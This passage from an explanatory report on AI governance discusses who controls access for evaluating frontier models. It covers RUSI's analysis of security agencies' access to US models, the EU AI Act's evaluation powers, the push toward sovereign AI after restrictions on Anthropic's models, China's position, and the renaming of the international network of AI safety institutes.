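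Companies have different reasons to accept security agencies, and may go along with a process whose fairness they doubt. RUSI points out that "trusted partner" status can be worth money, because it brings early access and may help a company win government contracts. Each company also negotiates with Washington alone, so it has little ground for refusing a request that its rivals have accepted. RUSI argues that a shared, published standard for access would make it easier to resist pressure. In June, Anthropic called for something similar, a transparent process set out in law.

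### Legitimacy abroad

People outside the United States can't vote for the officials who control access to American models, so their trust has to rest on fair procedure and results. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. These powers are public, whereas the American threshold is secret. But RUSI also reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so the office may see less than American testers do, even though its procedure is fairer.

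RUSI expects the June restrictions on Anthropic's models to push other countries towards building their own AI or using Chinese models that anyone can download. It cites a group of British firms, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a national programme in Singapore that builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of its examples predate the restrictions, such as a Latin American model announced in February, so the restrictions may have strengthened this trend but did not start it.

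China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed, in general terms, "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese research bodies set up a safety association to deal with foreign institutes. Chinese officials have reason to distrust the US center, which looks for backdoors in Chinese models and scores how closely the models agree with the Communist Party. They have been more willing to work with Britain. China attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and nominated an expert to the panel for the first International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the UK institute provided. That was before the institute changed its name. Nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese researchers or the Chinese public about the US center or the UK institute.

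The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, mostly rich allies of the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor India belonged. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

The new name drops "safety", which the US center had already dropped, and avoids "security", which the UK institute had adopted. The most likely explanation is that members with different politics could still agree on measurement. The new name may be slightly better for countries outside the network, since they can examine and use a method for measuring a model. It does not change any member's ties to its security agencies, and nine months later the US government still interrupted the coordinator's access to American models.

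Foreigners have to trust these bodies more when they can check less of their work. An Indian or Brazilian laboratory that doubts the US center's report on a DeepSeek model can download the model and repeat every test whose questions are public. It can't repeat a secret NSA test of an unreleased American model, so it has to trust the US government or ignore the result.
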